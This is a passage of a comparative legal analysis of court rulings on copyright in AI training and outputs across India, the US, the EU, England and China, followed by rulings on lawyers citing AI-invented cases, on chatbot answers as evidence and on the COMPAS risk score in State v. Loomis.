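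Bansal used the two San Francisco rulings selectively. He quoted Judge Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, which Alsup had used to dismiss the fear of a flood of competing works. Bansal then said *Kadrey* contained "similar observations". Both judges had found training transformative, but Judge Chhabria had specifically rejected the schoolchildren comparison in *Kadrey*, and Bansal did not mention this. A group of digital news publishers had even cited *Kadrey* to him on the harm AI could do to the market for news. Under Waldron's consensus standard, he would have had to discuss the disagreement, though doing so might not have changed the result, given ANI's lack of evidence.

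### Why the Munich ruling did not help ANI

ANI cited *GEMA* to show that ChatGPT memorises and reproduces its training data. Bansal distinguished the case on two grounds, one much stronger than the other.

The strong ground is that ANI's examples came from articles published in August and September 2024, but OpenAI had stopped collecting training data for the models in question by April 2024, so the models could not have memorised them. ChatGPT had probably fetched the articles from the web through RAG, which ANI had not included in its written claim. In Munich, GEMA had excluded the search function, so the lyrics must have come from the model. Sudheendra reports that Ramanujan made a similar point in Delhi, and agrees with him that a proper test of memorisation would require switching off web search. A future claimant in India could do that and rely on *GEMA* again.

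Bansal's other ground was that ANI had used adversarial prompts, which he defined as "carefully designed inputs that manipulate model outputs". ANI had asked ChatGPT what the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra told the media about a Pakistani rival, then asked it to say "exactly" what she had said. ChatGPT quoted part of her interview and added its own commentary. This hardly seems manipulative, since a reader who wants an accurate quotation might well ask the same thing, and the request resembles asking for the lyrics of a song. If other courts adopt such a broad idea of adversarial prompting, claimants will find it difficult to prove copying.

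The example was instead poor because, in Bansal's preliminary view, Chopra's mother, not ANI, owned the copyright in the quotation. He also compared the whole article with the whole answer, as Indian precedent required, and found no substantial similarity.

He turned to the expert evidence in *Kadrey* on how often models repeat their training data. Meta's expert could not get its Llama models to reproduce more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books. But Meta had trained those models not to repeat such text, and they are not OpenAI's, so the finding is weak evidence about ChatGPT. The Munich court's finding at least concerned OpenAI's own models.

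### The correction to paragraph 80

Paragraph 80 of the ruling originally attributed the *Kadrey* evidence to *Bartz*. On 27 July 2026, three days after the ruling, the Delhi High Court issued an order in which it said the error was inadvertent and corrected the name.

The slip is less serious than a fabricated citation. Both cases exist, and the quoted passage came from a real judgment and mentions Meta and Llama, so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake. It doesn't show that Bansal misunderstood either ruling or that anyone used AI to draft the paragraph. Someone working on the judgment may have begun to see *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as interchangeable, which would fit with Bansal's silence about their disagreement, but a simple drafting error is just as likely.

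Researchers could use the error to trace the Indian judgment's influence. If a later judgment or brief credits the 50-token finding to *Bartz*, its author probably took it from the uncorrected Indian judgment without checking the American one.

### The appeal

ANI appealed to a two-judge bench of the same court. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports ANI's argument that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not the broader doctrine of fair use. ANI argues that Section 52 sets out specific exceptions, and that the one for "private or personal use, including research" does not cover commercial exploitation on OpenAI's scale.

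Bansal would agree with the first part. He had even corrected "fair use" to "fair dealing" in his own list of issues. ANI therefore has to show either that he applied American law while calling it Indian, or that he read "private" too broadly. The second argument looks more promising, because the weakest parts of his reasoning about purpose draw on Indian rather than American law.

On 15 September the appeal judges told OpenAI to respond. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed a challenge on 21 November to a part of the July ruling that it lost, on whether Indian copyright law can apply to training abroad. OpenAI had argued before Bansal that Parliament had repeatedly widened the fair dealing clause and had expressly excluded commercial use wherever it meant to. The appeal was still pending at the end of November,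 with a further hearing listed for 5 December.

Even if ANI wins on fair dealing, it may not get an injunction. According to AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), Bansal also thought that money could compensate ANI, which had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, and that ANI could have blocked OpenAI's web crawlers but did not. Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news* quotes Bansal as adding that an injunction would be "detrimental to the growth of AI", particularly to language models under development in India. Judges can seldom use industrial policy to justify their reading of a statute, but the rules on interim injunctions let them consider the public interest, and Bansal did so openly.

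The commentary from the weeks after the ruling mentions no court that had cited it. Geist thinks it could matter in Canada, where news organisations are suing OpenAI in Ontario. He opposes a parliamentary committee's proposal to require consent for AI training, so he has some reason to stress the ruling's importance. *CCH* already binds an Ontario judge, so she would not need Bansal to explain it, but she might want to know how another court had applied it to a language model. She would also have to decide whether Bansal's interpretation of "private or personal use" helps with the Canadian statute, which lists research separately.

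## Where copyright rulings on AI training and outputs agree and differ

An Ontario judge who looked beyond Delhi for guidance would find a short list of cases that mostly answer different questions. Some concern the copying needed to train a model, while others concern the finished model or what it produces. Counting wins for each side therefore says little about whether the courts agree. These are the main cases:

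| Case | Decision | Material and AI system | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraman, Guangzhou | Internet Court, 8 Feb 2024 | Pictures of a Japanese superhero; image service | None known |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou | Internet Court, 2024 | The same superhero; platform for users' own image models | Upheld on appeal, Dec 2024 |
| *Kneschke v LAION* | Hamburg Regional Court, 27 Sep 2024 | One photograph; training dataset | Upheld on appeal, 10 Dec 2025; further appeal allowed |
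| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | US trial court, 23 Jun 2025 | Books; Claude | Settled |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | US trial court, 25 Jun 2025 | Books; Llama | Ruling left one claim about pirated files open |
| *Getty v Stability AI* | English High Court, 4 Nov 2025 | Photographs; Stable Diffusion | Getty's appeal pending |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | Munich Regional Court, 11 Nov 2025 | Lyrics of nine songs; ChatGPT | OpenAI's appeal pending |
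| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | US appeals court, 29 Sep 2026 | 2,243 case summaries; legal search tool | Upheld the trial ruling of Feb 2025 |
| *Like Company v Google* | Adviser's opinion, 3 Nov 2026 | News articles; Gemini | Judgment awaited |

### Training as copying

Almost every court that has ruled on whether AI training involves copying has decided that it does. A developer has to download and store a work before software can process it, and copyright statutes define copying broadly enough to include this. The EU's 2001 copyright directive, for example, covers temporary as well as permanent reproduction, "by any means and in any form". *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) applies that definition in *Like Company* and concludes that developers reproduce works both when they prepare the training data and when they train the model. An Advocate General is an independent adviser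 who proposes an answer before the Court of Justice rules.

The copying in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* was less direct. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a rival search tool on "bulk memos", sets of questions and answers that a contractor's lawyers wrote while consulting the headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas had to decide whether the memos copied the headnotes or only the underlying opinions. He considered it strong circumstantial evidence of copying if a memo resembled the headnote more than the opinion, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. He compared them without an expert because he used Westlaw himself. He found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported.

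The High Court in London did not decide whether training an AI model on copyrighted pictures infringes copyright. Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped its training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained its image generator in Britain. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later had the court's order record that she had not ruled on the point. *Getty* therefore cannot be correctly cited as permission to train on copyrighted pictures.

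The agreement on copying does not suggest that one court influenced another. Members of the Berne Convention must protect authors against reproduction "in any manner or form", so their judges start from similar definitions. Developers also seldom contested the claim that they had copied works, and mostly relied on defences. In *GEMA*, for instance, both sides accepted that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training.

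### Fair use in three American rulings

Developers won both San Francisco cases, though for different reasons. Judge Alsup called Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models "exceedingly transformative" and saw no market harm that copyright law should prevent. Judge Chhabria also found Meta's training transformative, but he gave more weight to the market. A model trained on novels might produce so many competing novels that people buy fewer of the originals, even if it never repeats a sentence from them. He expected many developers to lose to this argument, known as market dilution. Meta won because the 13 authors suing it barely made the argument and offered no real evidence for it. His decision therefore supports AI training in general much less than the result suggests.

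The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed with Bibas that ROSS's copying was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes this as the first appellate fight over AI training and fair use. The judges thought the case could be decided under familiar law, since ROSS had copied Westlaw's material to build a competing product. The tool also wrote nothing itself, but answered users' questions with passages from existing judicial opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

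A later judge could reconcile the three rulings by asking whether the trained system competes with the works used to train it. ROSS's tool plainly did, whereas the authors who sued in San Francisco failed to show that Claude or Llama did. But this question would not by itself settle most of the pending cases, because publishers and developers disagree about what counts as competition. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), who writes for the Copyright Alliance, a group representing copyright owners, argues that the ROSS decision is bad news for chatbot makers. The decision binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but those in California and New York, who are hearing many of the largest suits, can disagree with it.

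The decision also depends on the Third Circuit's disputed holding that the headnotes were protected by copyright. Copyright does not protect an idea, and under the merger doctrine it does not protect wording either if the idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A headnote that closely follows one sentence of a judicial opinion arguably falls under this rule. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got merger wrong. If so, ROSS copied little protected material, and the case is a poor guide to how fair use applies to a novel or a song.

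### The European mining exception

EU judges do not weigh the four fair use factors. They start from Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which requires member states to allow copying for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 has three conditions:

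- The person copying must have lawful access to the work.
- They may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires.
- The owner must not have expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For material online, the reservation has to be in a suitable form, such as one that machines can read.

Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research organisations, which owners cannot opt out of.

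The EU adopted these rules before ChatGPT existed, which raises the question of whether "mining" includes training a chatbot. The wording suggests that it does, because training consists largely of finding correlations between tokens. Opponents reply that legislators had analysis in mind, not systems that write new articles and songs. So far, German judges and the Advocate General have preferred the broader reading.

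In *Kneschke v LAION*, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a public dataset of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. LAION's software had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check the image against its description. The Hamburg Regional Court held that the exception for scientific research covered the download. In December 2025, Hamburg's higher court upheld the result and also applied the general exception. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading, but in ordinary English, which the judges did not think machines could reliably read in 2021. The ruling concerns preparing a dataset and does not decide whether a trained model infringes.

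The Munich judges dealt with a later stage, when a trained model may have memorised protected works. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* summarises their position as allowing mining for AI training only to the extent that the model does not memorise such works. They reasoned that mining extracts information about a work, whereas a model that memorises a lyric has copied the lyric itself. On this view, a developer could meet every condition of Article 4 and still infringe because its model memorised protected works. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges mentioned *Like Company* as the case in which the Court of Justice would clarify the directive.

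That clarification may not come in *Like Company*. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, alleged that Google had used its articles both to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training. The EU court's adviser, the Advocate General, considers those two inadmissible, according to the court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He says nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles. The company also relies on a press publishers' right that covers only the "online use" of their publications, and he does not regard training as an online use.

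Szpunar answered the questions anyway, for completeness, and concluded that Article 4 generally permits training. He also checked this reading against the three-step test, a set of conditions in Article 9 of the Berne Convention that EU law repeats, and found no need for a different answer. But he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

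His account of the opt-out is more practical. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he accepts robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors to a website, as well as Google's own opt-out setting. Even a sentence in the terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. This is compatible with the Hamburg appeal ruling. Both depend on what machines can read at the time of the copying, so a reservation that failed in 2021 might succeed in 2026.

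Lawyers in both the United States and the European Union can say that training is usually lawful, but the rules differ. A European newspaper can opt its articles out of text and data mining in advance, while an American newspaper has no such statutory right and has to persuade a judge afterwards that the use was unfair. The American newspaper can use proof of lost sales to make that case, but such proof is of little use to a European newspaper that failed to opt out.

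The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a similar conclusion about training through a third line of reasoning. It remarked that training could be reasonable use unless there was evidence that the developer aimed to exploit a work's original expression, had interfered with its normal use, or had unreasonably harmed the owner's interests. The last two conditions closely follow the three-step test, and Justice Bansal in Delhi compared his own questions to the same test. The two courts seem to have reasoned independently from a shared treaty.

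### Getty, GEMA and what a model contains

In *Getty*, the London court found that a model's weights (its parameters) did not infringe, while in *GEMA* the Munich court found that they were an infringing "fixation" of the works. Many commentators, including the law firm Herzog (2025), draw this contrast, but much of it comes from what each court had to decide.

By the end of the trial, Getty's main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). Such a claim can be brought against people who import or deal in infringing copies, whether or not they made them. Getty argued that Stability had brought its model's weights into Britain, and that the weights were an "infringing copy" because making them there would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

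Judge Smith agreed with part of this. According to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, she held that an infringing "article" can be intangible, so a model is not exempt merely because it is software. But she also held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained Getty's photographs, even though Stability had copied photographs to produce the weights.

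GEMA had much better evidence of memorisation. Asked for the words of well-known German songs with web search switched off, ChatGPT produced them almost verbatim. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* says this convinced the judges that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. Nobody could identify the parameters holding a particular verse, but the judges did not think this mattered. German law covers a fixation that people can perceive only with technical help, and the judges thought a prompt provided that help.

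Differences in the facts explain most of the split. Judge Smith ruled on a model that had stored no copy, and the Munich judges ruled on models from which users could retrieve the works, so both rulings could be correct. Given Getty's evidence, the Munich court would probably have found no copy either. Well-known lyrics are also easier to memorise than most agency photographs.

The statutes also explain part of the difference between the rulings. GEMA alleged direct copying, so it only had to show a reproduction in Germany. Getty had to bring its claim under rules written for imported goods. British law separately forbids storing a work electronically without permission, so a songwriter whose lyrics a model had memorised could sue a company that kept the model on a British server. *Getty* would not bar that claim unless a judge decided that memorising a work does not count as storing it.

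The two courts may truly disagree on that point. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the Munich judges confused statistical correlations with copies. He cites an estimate that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, which is far less than its training data. He infers that models cannot store entire works verbatim. But the estimate only shows that a model cannot store all of its training data. A song's lyrics take up about two kilobytes, so 450 megabytes could hold the lyrics of more than 200,000 songs.

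Wyczik also objects that the court relied on short fragments, including a chorus of 25 words. It is reasonable to worry that such fragments don't show how much of a work the model holds, but the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if a model that had never seen the chorus could predict each next word correctly half the time, it would get all 25 right only about once in 33 million attempts. The repeated tests and longer sequences he demands would still give later courts better evidence.

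He proposes recognizing a copy only when someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. This sensible limit would protect developers from claims based on elaborate attacks on their models. It may not help OpenAI, however, because people normally use ChatGPT by typing short requests.

For the purposes of his decision, the American judge Alsup assumed, in line with the Munich court's view of the technology, that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books. He still found the training fair, partly because the plaintiffs did not claim that any infringing text had reached users. Germany has no general fair use defence, so once a court there decides that a model contains a work, the developer needs a specific exception. OpenAI invoked the exception for works that appear incidentally in other material, but the judges held that the other material must itself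 be a work. Wyczik thinks this exception could be a key argument in OpenAI's appeal, because the EU directive says only "other material".

Appeals could reverse the two courts' positions. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty has permission to argue that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no copy, and that the judge saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" in the point. If Getty wins, British law could treat imported models as infringing even if they have memorised nothing, which would be stricter than *GEMA*. OpenAI's appeal in Germany is expected to focus on memorisation, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. The Munich appeal judges could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Advocate General discusses the trained model in *Like Company*, but he considers that part of his opinion hypothetical,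 so the court may leave the point for a later case.

### Responsibility for outputs

In *GEMA*, the judges held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT displayed, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and trained the models, and the users' prompts were too simple to shift responsibility to them. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* lists the consequences: an injunction, an order to disclose information, damages for a court to set later, and permission for GEMA to publish parts of the judgment in the press.

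The Chinese cases show that responsibility can extend beyond the company that trained the model. In one, the defendant ran a website that produced pictures of Ultraman through another company's model. The Guangzhou Internet Court held that the pictures infringed the rights holder's exclusive rights to copy and adapt the character. It ordered the website to prevent further infringement, for instance by filtering keywords, and to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). It refused to order the website to delete Ultraman images from the training data because the defendant had not trained the model. The judges also criticised the website for having no complaints procedure and not warning users about infringement.

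In Hangzhou, users of a platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman to adapt an image model so that it could draw him. The platform let them publish the adapted models for others to use. The court held the platform liable for helping users infringe because it profited from the service and could easily have noticed such a famous character. The court awarded 30,000 yuan.

The courts in London and San Francisco have said little about whether AI outputs infringe copyright. Getty dropped its copyright claim over Stable Diffusion's outputs, though it won a limited trade mark claim over pictures that carried its watermark. Judge Alsup noted that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not complained about outputs and could bring a different case if they found infringing ones.

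The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company* goes into the most detail, because he thought the questions about Gemini's answers were the ones that mattered. Gemini uses RAG to fetch current news. A user asked it to summarise a Like Company article about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer included the dimensions of a special pool, which the article did not mention.

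The press publishers' right protects the way an article expresses the news, not the facts in it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, its adviser would find a relevant reproduction if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall. The adviser would also find one if the chatbot's answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the reader no longer needs the original. If this happens systematically, the provider also infringes the publisher's separate right to make the article available to the public. The pool that Gemini invented probably helps Google here, since Gemini cannot have copied those details from the article. Rijo reports that the adviser doubts whether the example infringes at all.

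This test resembles the American question of whether a use substitutes for the original in the market. But in an American fair use case, courts weigh substitution with other factors after the claimant has shown copying. Here, substitution helps determine whether the answer counts as a reproduction at all. A publisher could therefore lose traffic to Gemini's accurate summaries and have no claim, as long as they expressed the facts differently from the original.

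Under the Advocate General's test, a provider would be liable if the infringing use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. The Guangzhou judges similarly looked at what precautions the website had taken, while the Munich judges put more weight on OpenAI's control of the model. These approaches will often lead to the same result, but a developer whose model reproduced a lyric despite good filters would have a respectable defence under the Advocate General's test and perhaps none in Munich.

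He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to this use. Critics question how much a right to refuse would help. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found this. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* raises a nearly opposite worry, that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by multinationals, without ensuring that creators consent or get a fair share of the money.

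The opinion does not bind the Court of Justice. In early November the judges had begun deliberating but had not set a date for the judgment.

### Pirated sources

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it used them for training. Judge Alsup held that training was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not, and that buying some of the same books later did not excuse the earlier downloads. The parties settled before an appeal court could review this distinction.

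Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria refused to judge the downloads separately from their purpose, which was to train Llama. He thought this transformative purpose counted in favour of the downloads too. He would have given the piracy more weight if the authors had shown that Meta's downloads helped the pirate libraries operate. He left open their claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others through the file-sharing system it used.

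In Europe, Article 4 of the directive largely settles the matter because it covers only "lawfully accessible" works. According to KIberblick, the Advocate General reads this to mean that developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection.

Suppose a developer downloads a novel from a pirate site, keeps it in a library and trains a model on it. Under Alsup's reasoning, the training is lawful but the library copy is not. Chhabria might excuse both if the author could not prove market harm. Under the Advocate General's reading, the mining exception would not cover even the training. This disagreement will probably last longer than the one over whether models count as copies, because better evidence cannot resolve it.

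### Agreement by question

Only the Delhi ruling cites a foreign source on any of the points where the courts agree. Similar statutes and treaties are enough to explain the other points of agreement, though later courts may also have read the earlier rulings.

| Question | Where courts agree | Where they differ | Basis of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is training copying? | Yes in the US, Germany and India, and in the EU opinion | England has not decided | Parallel: similar definitions of copying |
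| Does an exception cover training? | Usually, in San Francisco, Germany and Delhi, and in the EU opinion | No for ROSS's competing product; EU owners can opt out | Citation: Delhi used the San Francisco rulings. Parallel: Germany and the EU opinion share a directive |
| Is the model a copy? | No settled agreement | Munich: yes, if it has memorised the work. London: no, if it has never stored one | None |
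| Does the provider answer for outputs? | Often, in Munich and China, and in the EU opinion | Weight given to control and to precautions | Parallel: shared EU directives; separate Chinese law |
| Does piracy matter? | Yes for Alsup and in the EU opinion | Alsup still allows the training; Chhabria might excuse the download too | Parallel: different statutes |

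## False citations and AI-generated evidence

Courts agree far more about lawyers who cite invented cases than about copyright. Judges in the United States, Canada, Australia, England, South Africa and Singapore have all held lawyers responsible for checking what an AI system wrote. The law is less settled on whether AI output can serve as evidence.

### From Mata to Ayinde

*Mata v. Avianca* began when a serving cart hit a passenger's knee on a flight to New York. The airline argued that the passenger had sued too late, and his lawyer used ChatGPT to research a reply. The reply cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a colleague signed it without reading any of them. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

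In *Mata v. Avianca*, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York sanctioned lawyers without creating a new duty. Judge Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes lawyers answerable for what they file. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". He added that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early.

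The regulator for English barristers told them about *Mata* in a blog post in October 2023. Courts elsewhere were dealing with similar mistakes under their own rules. In *Zhang v Chen* (2024), a lawyer in British Columbia cited two cases invented by ChatGPT in a dispute over parenting time. The judge called this an abuse of process and made her pay for the extra work it caused. LIANS, which insures lawyers in Nova Scotia, says *Zhang* is increasingly cited in Canada. In early 2025, judges in South Africa (*Mavundla*) and Australia (*Valu*) referred lawyers to their professional regulators for citing nonexistent cases.

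England's leading ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), came on 6 June and covered two cases. In one, a junior barrister had cited invented rulings in a homelessness claim. One invented ruling had the citation number of a real case about a charity's business rates. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research in a claim for £89.4 million. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to nonexistent cases, including one attributed to the judge hearing the application.

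Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. They compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because published guidance had not been enough.

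An appendix to *Ayinde* describes 14 foreign rulings, nine of them American and the rest from Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The judges used these to show how widespread the problem was, but based the duty on English professional rules. They did not include *Mavundla*, although it was already several months old. The appendix says that in *Mata*, Castel imposed $5,000 on each of the two lawyers and on their firm, when he had imposed a single $5,000 penalty on all three jointly. A later judgment that repeats this mistake probably took its account of *Mata* from *Ayinde*.

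### Borrowing after Ayinde

A South African court cited *Ayinde* within 24 days of the ruling. In *Northbound Processing v. SA Diamond Regulator* (2025), a company wanted the regulator to release its licence to refine precious metals. While writing the judgment, the judge discovered that two cases cited for key points in the company's written argument did not exist. The company won anyway, but the judge referred its lawyers to the Legal Practice Council for investigation.

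The judge first endorsed *Mavundla*, then set out six points from *Ayinde*, mostly in the English court's own words, and held that they applied "with equal force" in South Africa. He left out the English judges' remark that freely available tools cannot do reliable legal research. The omission suited the facts, because the lawyer had used a subscription tool called Legal Genius, which was said to have been trained exclusively on South African law. Despite this copying, *Ayinde* probably did not change the result, because the judge made the same order as in *Mavundla*.

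The clearest evidence of influence comes from Singapore. In the High Court case *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (2025), a lawyer cited an invented case about moneylending. He called it a clerical error, then a "placeholder", before admitting that a junior colleague would have used an AI app. Assistant Registrar Tan Yu Qing ordered him to personally pay the other side S$800 (about US$620).

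To judge how serious the lawyer's conduct was, Tan took two factors from *Ayinde*: whether the lawyer had promptly given a full and truthful explanation, and how the fake case had affected the litigation. Other factors, such as whether he had meant to deceive the court, came from American and Canadian rulings. Tan also followed an Australian court's practice of leaving out the fake case's name, so that the judgment would not spread false information.

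The test for ordering a lawyer to pay costs also came from England, where the Court of Appeal set it out in 1994. Singapore's Court of Appeal adopted it in 1997. Under the test, a court considers whether the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, whether this caused unnecessary costs, and whether it is just to make the lawyer pay. Tan had to apply the test because it was already Singaporean law. Its earlier adoption made the newer English ruling easier to use, since both courts were asking the same questions about costs.

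Courts therefore recognized the duty to verify citations mostly through parallel reasoning. Lawyers already had to be competent and honest with the court, so judges could condemn fake citations without relying on foreign rulings. The facts also vary little, and a court can usually confirm that a case does not exist by searching for it. Judges borrowed more when deciding how serious the misconduct was and how to respond. However, courts that adopt the factors in *Ayinde* add little independent support for them because, as in an information cascade, they are relying on an earlier court's judgment.

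The duty also faces no organised opposition. Developers have little reason to object to a rule that makes lawyers responsible even when they bought a specialist tool. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the owner of Westlaw. According to Vaquill AI, a legal data company, the appeal judges said errors remained a risk "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." Courts might agree less if they had to decide whether the vendor should share the cost.

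### Sanctions by country

Kahn-Freund's test suggested that the duty would spread easily but that penalties would stay local. The following rulings mostly support this:

| Country | Ruling | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | *Mata* (2023) | One $5,000 penalty for two lawyers and their firm |
| United States | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | $110,204 against two lawyers |
| United States | *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |
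| Canada | *Zhang* (2024) | Lawyer pays the extra costs and checks her other files |
| Australia | *Valu* (2025) | Referral to regulator |
| England | *Ayinde* (2025) | Referrals to regulators |
| South Africa | *Northbound* (2025) | Referral to regulator |
| Singapore | *Tajudin* (2025) | S$800 in costs; lawyers must show clients the court's directions |

American judges use financial penalties more readily, partly because Rule 11 lets them impose whatever is enough to deter repetition. In *Tan*, the court treated a costs order mainly as compensation and left punishment to disciplinary proceedings. English courts have the harshest powers of the courts in the table. A lawyer who knowingly files false material can face up to two years in prison for contempt, and perverting the course of justice carries a maximum sentence of life. In *Ayinde*, the court decided against contempt proceedings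 for the barrister, partly because she was very junior, but warned that this leniency was "not a precedent".

Clients can also suffer for their lawyers' mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal in a trust dispute because their lawyer had cited nonexistent cases. An English judge also struck out a former solicitor's appeal against losing his licence after the man, who was representing himself, cited 25 fake cases.

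Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases grew from 116 cases in 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) to 1,522 cases by the end of May 2026. When the database covered 35 countries, LexBlog reported that the United States had the most cases, followed by Canada, Australia and Britain.

Vaquill AI analysed the version from 10 October 2026, in which 1,492 of the 2,184 cases, or 68%, were American. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyer cases, 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. More than half recorded neither, though some entries are incomplete or describe cases where the court had not yet decided on a penalty. The $110,204 in *Couvrette* is the largest amount in the American lawyer cases and is not typical of them.

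The database counts decisions that discuss AI-generated falsehoods, including ones that end in a warning, so its national totals do not show which courts are strictest. Judges have also begun to use it as a source. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a US appeals court cited Charlotin's count of 239 American cases involving lawyers. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of barristers in London, runs another international tracker and hopes it will help develop global standards.

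### Chatbot answers as proof

Litigants have also offered chatbot answers as evidence of facts. In 2023, the shoe company Christian Louboutin gave the Delhi High Court a ChatGPT answer as evidence that the company was known for spiked shoes. Justice Prathiba Singh refused to decide the case on that basis, because the answer depended on how the user phrased the question and might be wrong. In *Oakley v Information Commissioner* (2024), an English tribunal gave little weight to an AI answer because nobody had explained its sources or method.

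A New York court went further in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute about a family trust. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his estimate of the trust's losses, but could not remember what prompts he had used. The judge ran a similar calculation in Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. He held that lawyers must tell the court before offering AI-generated evidence, so the court can hold a hearing on whether the evidence is reliable.

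All three courts were concerned about evidence that the other side cannot properly test. Courts already knew this problem from cases about human experts, so none of the three needed to borrow the concern from another court. Some judges have been less careful when researching questions themselves. In 2024, a Dutch judge used ChatGPT to help estimate how long solar panels last, although the parties had no chance to question the chatbot's sources.

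### Risk scores and State v. Loomis

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on algorithmic evidence. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The report rated Loomis as high risk. Loomis argued that using it was unfair because the company kept its formula secret and the program relied on data about groups, not just about him.

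The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to warn judges that the formula was secret, that the scores were based on group data, and that some studies had questioned whether they treated minorities fairly. These warnings may do little good, since a judge who knows that a formula is secret still cannot check it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

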